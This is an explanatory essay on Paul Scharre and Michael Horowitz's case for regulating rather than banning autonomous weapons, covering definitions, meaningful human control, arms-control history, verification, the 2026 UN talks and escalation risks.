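# Paul Scharre, Michael Horowitz and CNAS on regulating rather than banning autonomous weapons

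## Autonomous weapons and what Scharre and Horowitz propose

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system, roughly, as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. Governments have not agreed on an international definition. Since 2014 they have discussed at the United Nations whether to ban such weapons, restrict them or leave them to the existing laws of war. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American defence scholars, argue that a general ban will fail and that narrower rules can still reduce the worst dangers. They published much of their case through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that takes no institutional positions, so the views in its publications are those of the people who wrote them.

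Both men helped to write the policy they comment on. Scharre fought in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army Ranger and later led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 of 2012, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. He published *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, in 2018 and is now executive vice president of CNAS. Horowitz is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. He was a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, and his office revised the directive, which was reissued in January 2023. Their knowledge of how militaries test and use weapons strengthens their work, but their role in writing the policy also gives them a stake in showing that the American approach is sound.

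### What counts as autonomous

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorted weapons by the human's role in choosing the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target or specific group of targets, and the machine helps to hit it. An early example is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. A submarine crew found a ship and fired at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of the propeller. Most guided missiles and bombs are semi-autonomous.

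A human-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Aegis system can shoot down incoming missiles this way, and in 2015 at least 30 countries had or were developing such defences. Engagements may be too fast for the operator to prevent a first mistaken shot, but the operator can halt the system before it makes more. Very few weapons then had more autonomy. One was the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern over a wide area and destroys enemy radars. The people who launch it know what sort of target it will strike but not which one.

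These categories are less distinct than they appear. Some air-to-air missiles leave the aircraft with no data on a particular target. They fly to a point, switch on a seeker and attack whatever matches. Scharre and Horowitz still counted them as semi-autonomous, because pilots fire them so that only the intended aircraft will be in view when the seeker starts. With a longer flight and a wider search area, the same missile becomes hard to tell apart from the Harpy.

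In October 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a research analyst at Georgetown University, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that autonomy is the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, and that it depends on human choices about use as well as on technology. They proposed asking "How autonomous is it?" They complained that people use the same few terms for a cruise missile that can fly without GPS and for a film robot that decides whom to kill. They also distinguished weapons from software that recommends targets to commanders, since humans still decide whether to pass those targets on for attack.

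In their 2015 paper, Scharre and Horowitz treated the human's role, the machine's complexity and the task it performs as separate questions. A landmine is about as simple as a toaster, and both work without supervision once someone has set them, so the difference in risk comes entirely from what they do.

This matters for a ban because a treaty has to define what it forbids. Scharre objected early, in CNAS's *Before Anyone Bans Killer Robots, We Have to Define What They Are* (2015), that campaigners wanted to outlaw killer robots, "but nobody is sure what that is". The difficulty is real, but it does not rule out a ban, because a law can draw a line across a continuum, as a speed limit does.

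Horowitz's emphasis has also shifted. In 2015 he and Scharre wrote that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong, since people were worried about the future. By March 2026, in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he was stressing that some 40 militaries had deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. Some of the case against prohibition therefore depends on which usage the speaker picks, because a ban on future weapons alone would remove almost nothing from current arsenals, while a ban that included ships' missile defences would sound reckless.

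### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and states have tried to get round the problem of definition by asking how much control humans keep. Their usual phrase, "meaningful human control", came from the campaign group Article 36 in 2013. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a short primer for CNAS, tried to give it content. They read the campaigners' proposals, looked at how soldiers, pilots and naval crews control their weapons now, and arrived at three components:

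1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over it.

The primer describes a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Although a human fires every shot, this fails the test of meaningful human control because the person has no idea what the weapon is firing at or why. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range passes, even though everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, because the pilot weighs that information before deciding.

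Horowitz and Scharre rejected stricter definitions. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, had proposed in 2014 that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. They answered that nobody has ever been able to call back a stone from a sling. They thought a definition that ruled out weapons already in uncontroversial use would never win support.

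That argument is persuasive as a forecast of what governments will accept, but using it to set a standard treats current practice as good enough, and current practice has gone wrong. Scharre and Horowitz cited the US Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots, as a real case in which nobody might be responsible for an error. The Patriot is also one of the established defensive systems whose use they took as a guide to what control means.

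Scharre and Horowitz did not say whether states should adopt the concept of meaningful human control. They took no position on whether it restates existing law or adds a new rule, and they did not settle whether control must cover each attack or only the wider operation. In their last paragraph, they left open whether it is "the right concept" at all.

### The five measures of 2024

Nine years later, Scharre (2024) was more definite. His *Foreign Affairs* article *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* proposed five measures that governments could pursue together or separately. The Ukrainian company Saker had said that its drone was already carrying out autonomous attacks on a small scale, and Scharre thought little time was left to make rules.

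Scharre's first measure is a minimum standard of human involvement. Before anyone authorises an attack, a human must have specific and sufficient information about the intended target, the weapon, the environment and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. States could also limit the area, duration and targets of any use of an autonomous weapon. He proposes this standard because he fears the pressure to automate. Jamming makes remotely piloted drones useless, which gives militaries a reason to let them operate alone, and each side's automation pushes the other to speed up. A minimum standard would preserve human judgment where it matters most, in authorising the attack. Scharre conceded that such a rule would legitimise autonomous weapons used in compliance with it.

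The second measure is a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target people rather than vehicles, equipment or missiles. Scharre argues that many fighters wear no uniform, and that an algorithm would struggle to tell a combatant with a rifle from a farmer guarding his land, or a real surrender from a feigned one. He told 80,000 Hours that software trained on enough images could probably become better than people at telling a rifle from a rake. It would be harder to tell whether the person holding the rifle is an enemy, because that depends on local custom and on what he was doing a few minutes earlier, which cannot be seen in a picture of the weapon. Scharre concluded that the harm from these weapons would far exceed their military value, and that states should act before their use spreads.

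The other three measures deal with accidents and escalation. The United States would share its best practices for testing military AI, much as it already explains its process for legal reviews of weapons without releasing the reviews. The United States and the United Kingdom would press the other nuclear powers to agree to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. States would also adopt rules for how autonomous drones operate around each other at sea and in the air, modeled on a 1972 agreement between the US and Soviet navies.

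Scharre gave two reasons for thinking a total ban unlikely, and they are hard to reconcile. In the middle of the article he wrote that the harms and military value of autonomous weapons are both still unknown, so governments will not give them up based on a guess. By the end he wrote that their military value was "simply too great" for a ban to succeed. The first reason also creates a problem for his second measure, because if nobody can yet weigh harm against value, it is unclear how he can do so for anti-personnel weapons. His best answer is probably that the difficulty of identifying a combatant is already known. His practical argument is less open to objection. Russia and the United States oppose a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and he regards a ban without the major military powers as meaningless.

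### The treaty that Human Rights Watch wants

Scharre said the campaigners wanted to ban autonomous weapons, and he called the choice between a total ban and no restrictions misleading. But the main campaigners had already moved to a position between the two. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes a treaty with three parts. States would accept a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. They would prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, and weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people as targets. For all other weapons that select and engage targets, states would accept positive obligations, which could include limits on where, for how long and against what the weapons may operate.

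The overlap with Scharre's list is large. Both would set a general standard for human involvement, forbid autonomous attacks on people, and let militaries keep using other autonomous weapons within limits of area, time and target. Both also appear to allow a weapon that attacks crewed tanks, as long as humans keep enough control over it. Much of the confusion comes from differing definitions. Human Rights Watch uses "fully autonomous weapons" to mean systems that operate without meaningful human control, a much smaller group than the US definition of an autonomous weapon covers. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) similarly criticizes "ban or bust" talk, which may hide points on which states already agree.

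The organisation's position in 2026 fits the same description. Speaking for it at the UN talks on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty praised the draft text's "structure of prohibitions and regulations" and urged states to adopt it as it stood or in a stronger form (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). She wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people, but said this could wait for negotiations. The group of experts adopted its report three days later (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

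Scharre and Human Rights Watch still disagree on important points. Scharre proposes no equivalent of the first prohibition, which would cover complex machine-learning systems with unpredictable effects and bar states from developing, producing or using them. His minimum standard governs how people use a weapon, and he would accept it as a political declaration, whereas Human Rights Watch wants binding law. The organisation also expects a treaty to influence countries that refuse to join it, because a clear prohibition stigmatises the weapon. Scharre's remark about the major powers gives little reason to expect this.

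Even where Scharre and Human Rights Watch agree, on banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons, their reasons differ. Human Rights Watch holds that killing people on the basis of sensor data violates their dignity, and that the data may be biased. Scharre's 2024 argument is based on the risk of error. If machines came to distinguish combatants from civilians more reliably than soldiers do, his argument would lose most of its force, but the argument from dignity would be unaffected. An alliance between supporters of the two positions could therefore break up as the technology improves.

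### Where Scharre and Horowitz part company

Horowitz's position is further from the campaigners' than Scharre's is. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, Horowitz (2025) tried to correct three beliefs about the Pentagon's directive: that it prohibits some or all autonomous weapons, that it requires a human in the loop, and that it restricts research and prototypes. He thought the second belief was the most damaging. The directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and a commander can exercise judgment well before a weapon finds its target.

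Horowitz worked through increasingly difficult cases. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, engages missiles automatically after an operator switches it to that mode. A future air-to-air missile might use computer vision to search for its target, and no one could overrule it after launch. An uncrewed aircraft might hunt enemy bombers on a mission that a commander has approved. In each case, Horowitz argued, a person exercises judgment in deciding to use the weapon, and that person is accountable. He thought an autonomous tank would be harder to justify because it would encounter so many kinds of targets and circumstances. He wanted officials to stop using the word "loop" because it suggests continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided weapons lack.

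Scharre acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that keeping humans in the loop is a common belief among senior officers, not official policy. His minimum standard might well permit the aircraft that hunts bombers if the mission had tight enough limits. He and Horowitz differ most clearly on weapons that target people. Horowitz agreed that it is much easier to show that a system can identify ships or planes than that it can judge who is a combatant. He left that problem to testing and legal review, whereas Scharre wants states to rule the weapons out in advance. Horowitz also defended the US government's objection to the phrase "meaningful human control", which he thought implied more supervision than many existing weapons receive. Scharre was still using the idea in 2024, when he wrote about the limits needed for human control to be meaningful.

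They also differ on what slows the American military down. Horowitz argues that false beliefs about the directive themselves create barriers. Scharre, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), called it a fallacy to blame policy or ethical concerns, and pointed to bureaucracy, slow procurement and military cultures that resist change. Both explanations can be partly true, since a misread rule does most harm in a cautious bureaucracy. But only Horowitz's explanation makes clearer messaging about the rules a priority.

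On international rules, Horowitz has long preferred modest steps. In his 2021 slides for GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, he saw promise in standard setting and in confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of unintended war without limiting arsenals. In February 2026, after China, Russia, Israel and the United States declined to sign a declaration on military AI, he warned that UN efforts to create binding rules risked losing touch with "on-the-ground realities", as quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In his 2024 article, Scharre kept a binding rule among the options.

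A disagreement about responsibility underlies these differences. Horowitz told Schneider that ethical objections are "not that persuasive" when a weapon hits its target more reliably than a tired soldier and a human remains accountable for using it. He worried more about senior leaders who trust AI advice too readily. Scharre wrote in March 2026 that autonomy is not inherently illegal or unethical, but formal accountability does not fully satisfy him. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he worried that people who authorise automated attacks might gradually stop feeling responsible for them, and he asked whether wars would become more likely or deadlier if nobody was troubled by the killing.

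Horowitz's case against further prohibitions also depends on the Pentagon following its own rules. When Schneider pressed him on this, he replied that a department that ignored the law would be a problem of law, not of AI. That is fair, but the rules themselves may be changing. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had apparently removed the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment, the standard Horowitz had offered in place of a human in the loop.

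## What past weapons bans and the UN talks show

Scharre bases his forecast that a general ban will fail on history as well as on the positions of today's governments. He devoted a chapter of *Army of None* to the mixed record of arms control and returned to the subject in a doctoral thesis at King's College London. He and Megan Lamberth, an associate fellow at CNAS, gave the fullest version in a CNAS report, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They asked why some attempts to restrain weapons succeed while others fail, and what the pattern implies for military AI. Horowitz commented on a draft of the report.

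### The cases and the two tests

Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as a success when it restrains states in developing, producing, deploying or using a weapon. By that standard, a treaty fails if every state signs it but none obeys it. A treaty with a few violators can still succeed, and so can a tacit understanding.

Their appendix applies this standard to 44 entries, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The table comes from Scharre's thesis and gives each entry a short verdict. Six entries failed, three were short-lived, and the outcomes of three ancient rules are unknown. The authors rate most of the other 32 as at least partly successful, although some of these, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, collapsed after the Cold War.

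These numbers don't measure how often arms control succeeds. Scharre and Lamberth give no rule for choosing cases, and a list of attempts leaves out the weapons that no government ever tried to control. They call arms control the exception. The entries also overlap, since chemical weapons account for four of them and the treaties that created nuclear-free zones appear twice.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the verdicts by asking whether a limit is desirable and whether it is feasible, an approach they adapted from the work of the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts and Crootof both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the main influence on whether states will accept limits. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and threats to stability or the social order. Feasibility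 depends on how clear the line is, whether forces can obey it, whether states can check on each other, and how many states have to take part. Reciprocity matters throughout. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in the heat of war, fear of retaliation restrains armies more than law or foreign opinion does.

### From the crossbow to the blinding laser

Pope Urban II banned using the crossbow against Christians in 1097, and Innocent II repeated the ban in 1139. The motive was probably political, since the weapon let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight. The ban failed. Crossbows were widespread by the end of the 12th century because they were effective, and a ruler who gave them up risked facing an enemy who had not. Japan's rulers, by contrast, let firearms all but disappear for about 250 years, but they had weak neighbours and few enemies at home, so they lost very little by doing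 so.

One ban on poison gas failed and a later one largely held. In 1899 the European powers agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the Allied lines. Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain retaliated with gas, and soon both sides were firing it in shells.

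States agreed a new ban in 1925. In the Second World War all the major powers had chemical weapons but hardly used them on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this mainly to armies knowing by then that gas would not change the outcome of a battle much and that the enemy would reply in kind. They think the treaty helped by marking a line that both sides could recognise. They cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and when, while "no gas" is unambiguous. The restraint did not extend to victims who could not retaliate. Japan used gas against China, which had no chemical weapons.

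The rules on submarine warfare failed for a different reason. Maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and to provide for the crew's safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only advantage, and it had no room for rescued sailors. German submarines mostly followed the rules in 1914, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile, which made compliance nearly suicidal. Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917. Governments reaffirmed much the same rules in 1930 and 1936, but Germany began to abandon them within weeks of the start of war in 1939.

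Of the past bans, the one on blinding lasers looks most like a precedent for new technology. In 1995 states added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently. Many militaries could build such a weapon, but Scharre and Lamberth found that none had fielded one. The ban is narrow enough that armies lose little, since they may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. It also defines the banned weapons by their purpose, and that definition goes out of date more slowly than a technical specification would.

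The protocol on blinding lasers shows that states can ban a weapon before anyone uses it. Crootof has nevertheless called it a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. The two cases do differ on military value, because militaries can use dazzlers for much of what a blinding laser would do but have no such easy substitute for autonomy when an enemy jams radio links.

### Applying the tests to autonomous weapons

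Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. A pledge of "no AI" would be less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what AI is and because many of its military uses, such as predicting when an engine will need repair, have nothing to do with weapons. States have still managed to control particular products of a general technology, such as exploding bullets, so Scharre and Lamberth look for narrow limits on specific applications.

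A general ban on autonomous weapons does badly on both tests. The weapons have high military value because a drone that needs no radio link keeps working under jamming. They are less distinctively horrifying than gas, since an autonomous drone kills a soldier with the same explosive as a piloted one, so the objection has to concern mistaken targets, instability or human dignity. It is also unclear which weapons a ban would cover, as some definitions include missile defences that navies have used for decades. Many states would have to agree to the ban because they can build these weapons from commercial parts.

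The submarine case illustrates the risk of a treaty that requires an operator to approve every attack. A drone whose communications were jammed could comply only by abandoning its mission, much as a submarine could comply only by surfacing. Scharre's minimum standard of human involvement avoids this problem because a commander can meet it before launch.

But his standard is a matter of degree, and it leaves open how much information about a target is enough and how large an area is too large. Scharre and Lamberth describe how a similar restraint collapsed in 1940. Britain and Germany were both trying to bomb only military targets when several German bombers got lost at night and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and soon neither side was holding back. An autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target could set off the same kind of escalation.

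Past bans offer more support for Scharre's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans mines that people set off but not mines that vehicles set off. By 2022 it had 164 members, and states had destroyed or removed more than 53 million anti-personnel mines from their arsenals. The precedent is imperfect, because a mine's fuse is a physical part, whereas a drone that hunts tanks might need only new software to hunt people. The treaty has also weakened since Scharre and Lamberth wrote. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, announced that they would leave it.

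### Checking what software does

States that accept limits still need to know whether their rivals are cheating. An autonomous missile can look exactly like one that depends on an operator. Outsiders may be able to see its sensors, but not the program that interprets their data. Scharre and Lamberth consider four remedies.

One is inspection of the weapons and their code. Governments would fear that inspectors might learn how to defeat the weapons, and a cheating government could load forbidden software onto thousands of them after the inspectors left. Continuous monitoring might eventually prevent this, but a routine update on the eve of a conflict could trigger an alert and lead other states to believe that someone was breaking the agreement. For now the authors consider inspections a weak solution.

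States could instead limit features that outsiders can see, such as size, endurance or payload. If they banned all small armed drones, they would not have to tell smart ones from simple ones. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, whether or not the missiles carried nuclear warheads. Of the four remedies, this is probably the easiest to check, but also the one states are least likely to accept, because they would have to give up far more than smart drones. Russia and Ukraine fight with small armed drones every day.

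Rules on observable behaviour would not require access to anyone's code. States could agree, for example, on how robotic ships should act near other vessels. The approach does not work where outsiders cannot see the behaviour, as with AI in nuclear command. A software update could also change a weapon's behaviour as quickly as it could change the weapon's targets. Attacks on land are also difficult. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, noted that when a drone flies under jamming, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike.

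Castellanos-Jankiewicz used this to argue for a binding treaty, but it is a problem for any rule, including Scharre's. His minimum standard depends on what a person knew before authorising an attack. A rival would find it hard to check which weapons a state possesses, and even harder to check what its commanders knew.

The last remedy is to control computing hardware. Chip production depends on a few bottlenecks, so if a forbidden capability needed advanced chips, the countries that controlled the supply could restrict access to them. In 2020 the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment. Scharre and Lamberth argue that export controls at such bottlenecks could keep the industry concentrated and so preserve the option of arms control later. They also warn that a country without access has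 more reason to build its own industry, which would spread the technology the controls were meant to contain. More efficient training methods could also weaken the controls by reducing the computing power needed to develop AI.

Limits on large data centres may slow the training of the biggest models, but they would do little about a targeting program that runs on a small chip. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reported that a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three Ukrainians in July 2026, steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

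One discouraging example in the 2022 report is the Missile Technology Control Regime, set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles and uncrewed aircraft. It has struggled as drones have proliferated. Scharre and Lamberth call such arrangements, in effect, "security cartels", because the members keep the technology they deny to others. That may be useful to the members, but it gives their rivals no reason to accept restraint.

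### The evidence for complete bans

Scharre and Lamberth also found that simple, complete bans have generally lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The pattern is clear when the entries in their appendix are grouped by type of rule:

| Type of rule | Entries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on development, production, stockpiling and use | 4 | All generally successful, with some exceptions |
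| Ban on use only | 16 | 8 wholly or mostly successful, 3 failures, 1 short-lived, 1 out of date but followed in spirit, 3 unknown |
| Regulated use | 3 | 2 failures, 1 mixed |

The grouping probably understates the difference. The table lists the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities as a ban, but elsewhere the authors treat it as a rule that allowed bombing in some places but not others.

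This evidence favours the campaigners. Human Rights Watch likewise argued in 2020 that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and enforce. Land mines are the most direct comparison, because states tried both regulation and a ban. A CCW protocol of 1980 required armies to keep mines away from civilians or mark the minefields. By the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries, and a total ban followed in 1997. Scharre and Lamberth even suggest that arms control for submarines and aircraft might have worked if states had tried to ban them entirely.

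They answer that many successful bans covered weapons of little military value. A clear rule helps states coordinate, but it cannot save a ban on a weapon they believe they need, as the failed papal bans on the crossbow showed. They add that complicated rules can work in the right conditions, as they did in the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had only two parties and applied in peacetime.

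Scharre and Lamberth also observe that the bans on land mines and cluster munitions are less simple than they appear. Members promise never to use the weapons "under any circumstances", but the definitions let them keep anti-vehicle mines and certain shells that release smaller munitions. This helps the campaigners too, since the treaty that Human Rights Watch wants would also combine a firm prohibition with a definition that leaves many autonomous weapons lawful. Scharre and Lamberth would reply that negotiators can write detailed exceptions for weapons that already exist but cannot predict how a new technology will develop. That reply was stronger in 2022 than it is now that armies have used autonomous drones in combat.

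These selected cases show that states can ban a weapon in advance, as they did with the laser protocol, and can hold back a useful one, as they did with gas in the Second World War. The cases cannot show how much a ban's simplicity matters by itself, because simple bans often concern weapons that few armies want, and there are only three examples of regulated use.

Two bans on gas offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since both were fairly simple and covered the same kind of weapon. The earlier one failed and the later one held, mainly because armies had learned how little gas achieved. This supports Scharre's doubts about a general ban on autonomous weapons, but not the hope that detailed rules will survive where a ban would not, since states also abandoned the rules on submarines out of military necessity. Of Scharre's proposals, the narrow ban on weapons that target people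 has the most historical support.

### Norms, treaties and the talks in Geneva

Scharre and Lamberth concluded that whether an agreement is legally binding seems to have "little to no bearing" on its success. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from arms races in anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. The appendix lists six cases of tacit restraint or non-binding arrangements, none of which failed.

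The comparison makes informal norms look more effective than they are because, unlike broken treaties, tacit understandings that never took hold leave no record for historians to list. Treaties can also organise work that norms cannot. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, states had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stockpiles by 2022, and an international body had verified the destruction.

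A government can lose interest in a voluntary political declaration without having to withdraw from anything, so legal status matters more than the authors think. The United States launched such a declaration in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It sets out good practice on matters such as testing, training and legal review, but prohibits nothing. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. The US commitment has become harder to judge since February 2026, when the United States declined to sign a separate declaration on military AI.

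The CCW could produce binding law, but it works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Scharre and Lamberth call it an "extremely weak body" whose agreements contain only what every member will accept. In a 2018 talk, published by the Carnegie Council as *Army of None*, Scharre estimated that five years of UN discussions on autonomous weapons had included about five weeks of meetings. He said it took the first year to convince everyone that the subject was not existing drones.

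Opponents of land mines avoided the CCW's consensus rule by negotiating a ban outside it. Only 14 states supported a ban when the CCW took up the issue in 1995, and the protocol it adopted the following year still allowed anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to separate talks, and 122 signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997.

Support for binding rules on autonomous weapons had grown much broader by the autumn of 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed that CCW members negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, and a group of seven countries wanted one in 2027. Halfway through the November conference in Geneva, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support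 a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 belonged to the CCW, they made up about three-quarters of its 128 members.

Russian objections defeated a mandate for a binding treaty after an all-night session that ended on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) listed both the United States and Russia among the countries reluctant to accept a binding agreement.

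Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed the failure to agree on a specific mandate for binding rules, while The New Indian Express led with the agreement to continue the talks. Both accounts are accurate, but there is little reason to expect a strong text because the CCW works by consensus. It last restricted a type of weapon in the 1990s, and its 2003 protocol deals with clearing explosives after a war.

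The outcome fits Scharre's prediction that major military powers would refuse a ban, but his own report with Lamberth contains evidence against his 2024 claim that a ban without them would be meaningless. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but in 2014 it pledged not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. It also changed its policy on cluster munitions after other states banned them, though it still sent some to Ukraine in 2023, which shows the limits of such influence. The states that wanted a binding treaty in Geneva could still negotiate one among themselves, as the opponents of land mines did. They would probably get a clearer text than the CCW can produce, but they would have to rely on stigma to influence Russia and the United States.

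## Speed, escalation and confidence-building measures

Horowitz and Scharre argue for confidence-building measures because even governments that refuse to give up autonomous weapons have reason to fear a war none of them wants. They say these weapons could endanger stability even when they work as designed, because they may fight faster than people can follow. They support this argument with reasoning and analogy, not observation of autonomous forces in a crisis.

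### Horowitz's argument about speed

Horowitz set out the theory in *When Speed Kills*, published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019. He started from the premise that autonomous weapons may speed up operations and reduce human control over battlefield choices. He then used earlier research and military history to examine how these changes would affect arms races, crises and wars already under way.

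His answers depend heavily on uncertainty, because governments do not yet know what military AI will be able to do and cannot see how a rival has programmed its weapons. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137* for the scholarly forum H-Diplo, noted that a rival's progress is hard to judge because AI research serves civilian as well as military purposes.

In peacetime, a government that fears a rival is ahead may rush to field its own weapons, but officers are reluctant to rely on unproven ones. Horowitz thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to disturb peacetime stability in the short term but was less sure about the long term. Scharre took a similar view in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), where he saw military competition but no arms race and warned that states might cut corners on testing if they believed they were in a race. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000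 Hours, reported his estimate that AI accounted for roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget.

In a crisis, each side would have a reason to strike first if an attack by fast weapons could decide a war before the victim responded. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warned that fighting at machine speed can bring victory or defeat more quickly.

However, uncertainty may hold leaders back. They may doubt that their own weapons will work, and they do not know what rules the enemy's weapons will follow in response. The ignorance that encourages an arms race could therefore also discourage a first strike. But this restraint is unlikely to last, because leaders would lose some of their doubts as the weapons improved, while the advantage of moving first would remain.

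Horowitz and Scharre argued in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that the loss of human control becomes the larger problem once a war has begun. A weapon might fire on civilians or on its own side, as soldiers sometimes do, and the fighting might escalate before anyone could intervene. Ending the war could also be difficult, because a weapon that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to stop. They compared this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after a peace treaty had been signed because the news had not reached them.

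In the same journal issue as Horowitz's article, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied Cold War advances in nuclear weapons, precision targeting and command systems. According to Grauer's summary, she found that these technologies rarely created a reason to escalate by themselves and more often sped up pressures that came from political and military decisions. If autonomous weapons work the same way, they will be most dangerous where leaders have already chosen risky plans.

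Horowitz was cautious about treaties, because negotiators would struggle to write binding limits on a technology they did not yet understand.

### Flash crashes and flash wars

Scharre explains the danger of speed by comparing war to the stock market. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law attributes this flash crash to interactions between trading algorithms. In *Foreign Policy* (2018), Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which military systems would escalate a conflict in the same way. He told 80,000 Hours that people cannot intervene in milliseconds.

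The comparison is good in several respects. Banks and armies both keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can test in advance how rival programs will interact. Even simple programs can interact in complicated ways, and they can cause a disaster together even when each follows its instructions. Competition also makes it risky to slow down. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

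The comparison does not hold for stopping, because markets have safeguards that war lacks. After 2010, regulators installed circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. Everyone has to stop at once, so no trader falls behind by stopping. No authority can make opposing armies stop in this way. Exchanges can also cancel mistaken trades, but nobody can undo a mistaken attack that sinks a ship.

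War is also slower than trading in most respects. Ships, aircraft and ammunition take time to move, but cyberattacks already happen at machine speed. A flash war is therefore easiest to imagine in cyberspace, or between forces already within range of each other.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests building circuit breakers into military AI. A state could program its weapons to pause when a situation changed too fast. Pausing would carry little risk on a peacetime patrol, but in a war, a weapon that paused while the enemy's kept firing might be destroyed, so each side would want the other to stop first.

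Malfunctions add to the danger. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a CNAS report, examined what could happen when an autonomous weapon fails. Scharre was worried about design failures, hacking, spoofed signals and manipulation by adversaries, as Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* article *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*. The harm depends on how long the weapon can keep attacking before a person steps in. An operator who sees a semi-autonomous weapon hit the wrong target can refuse to choose another. An autonomous weapon might keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition, and if an army had many weapons with the same flaw, they could all fail together.

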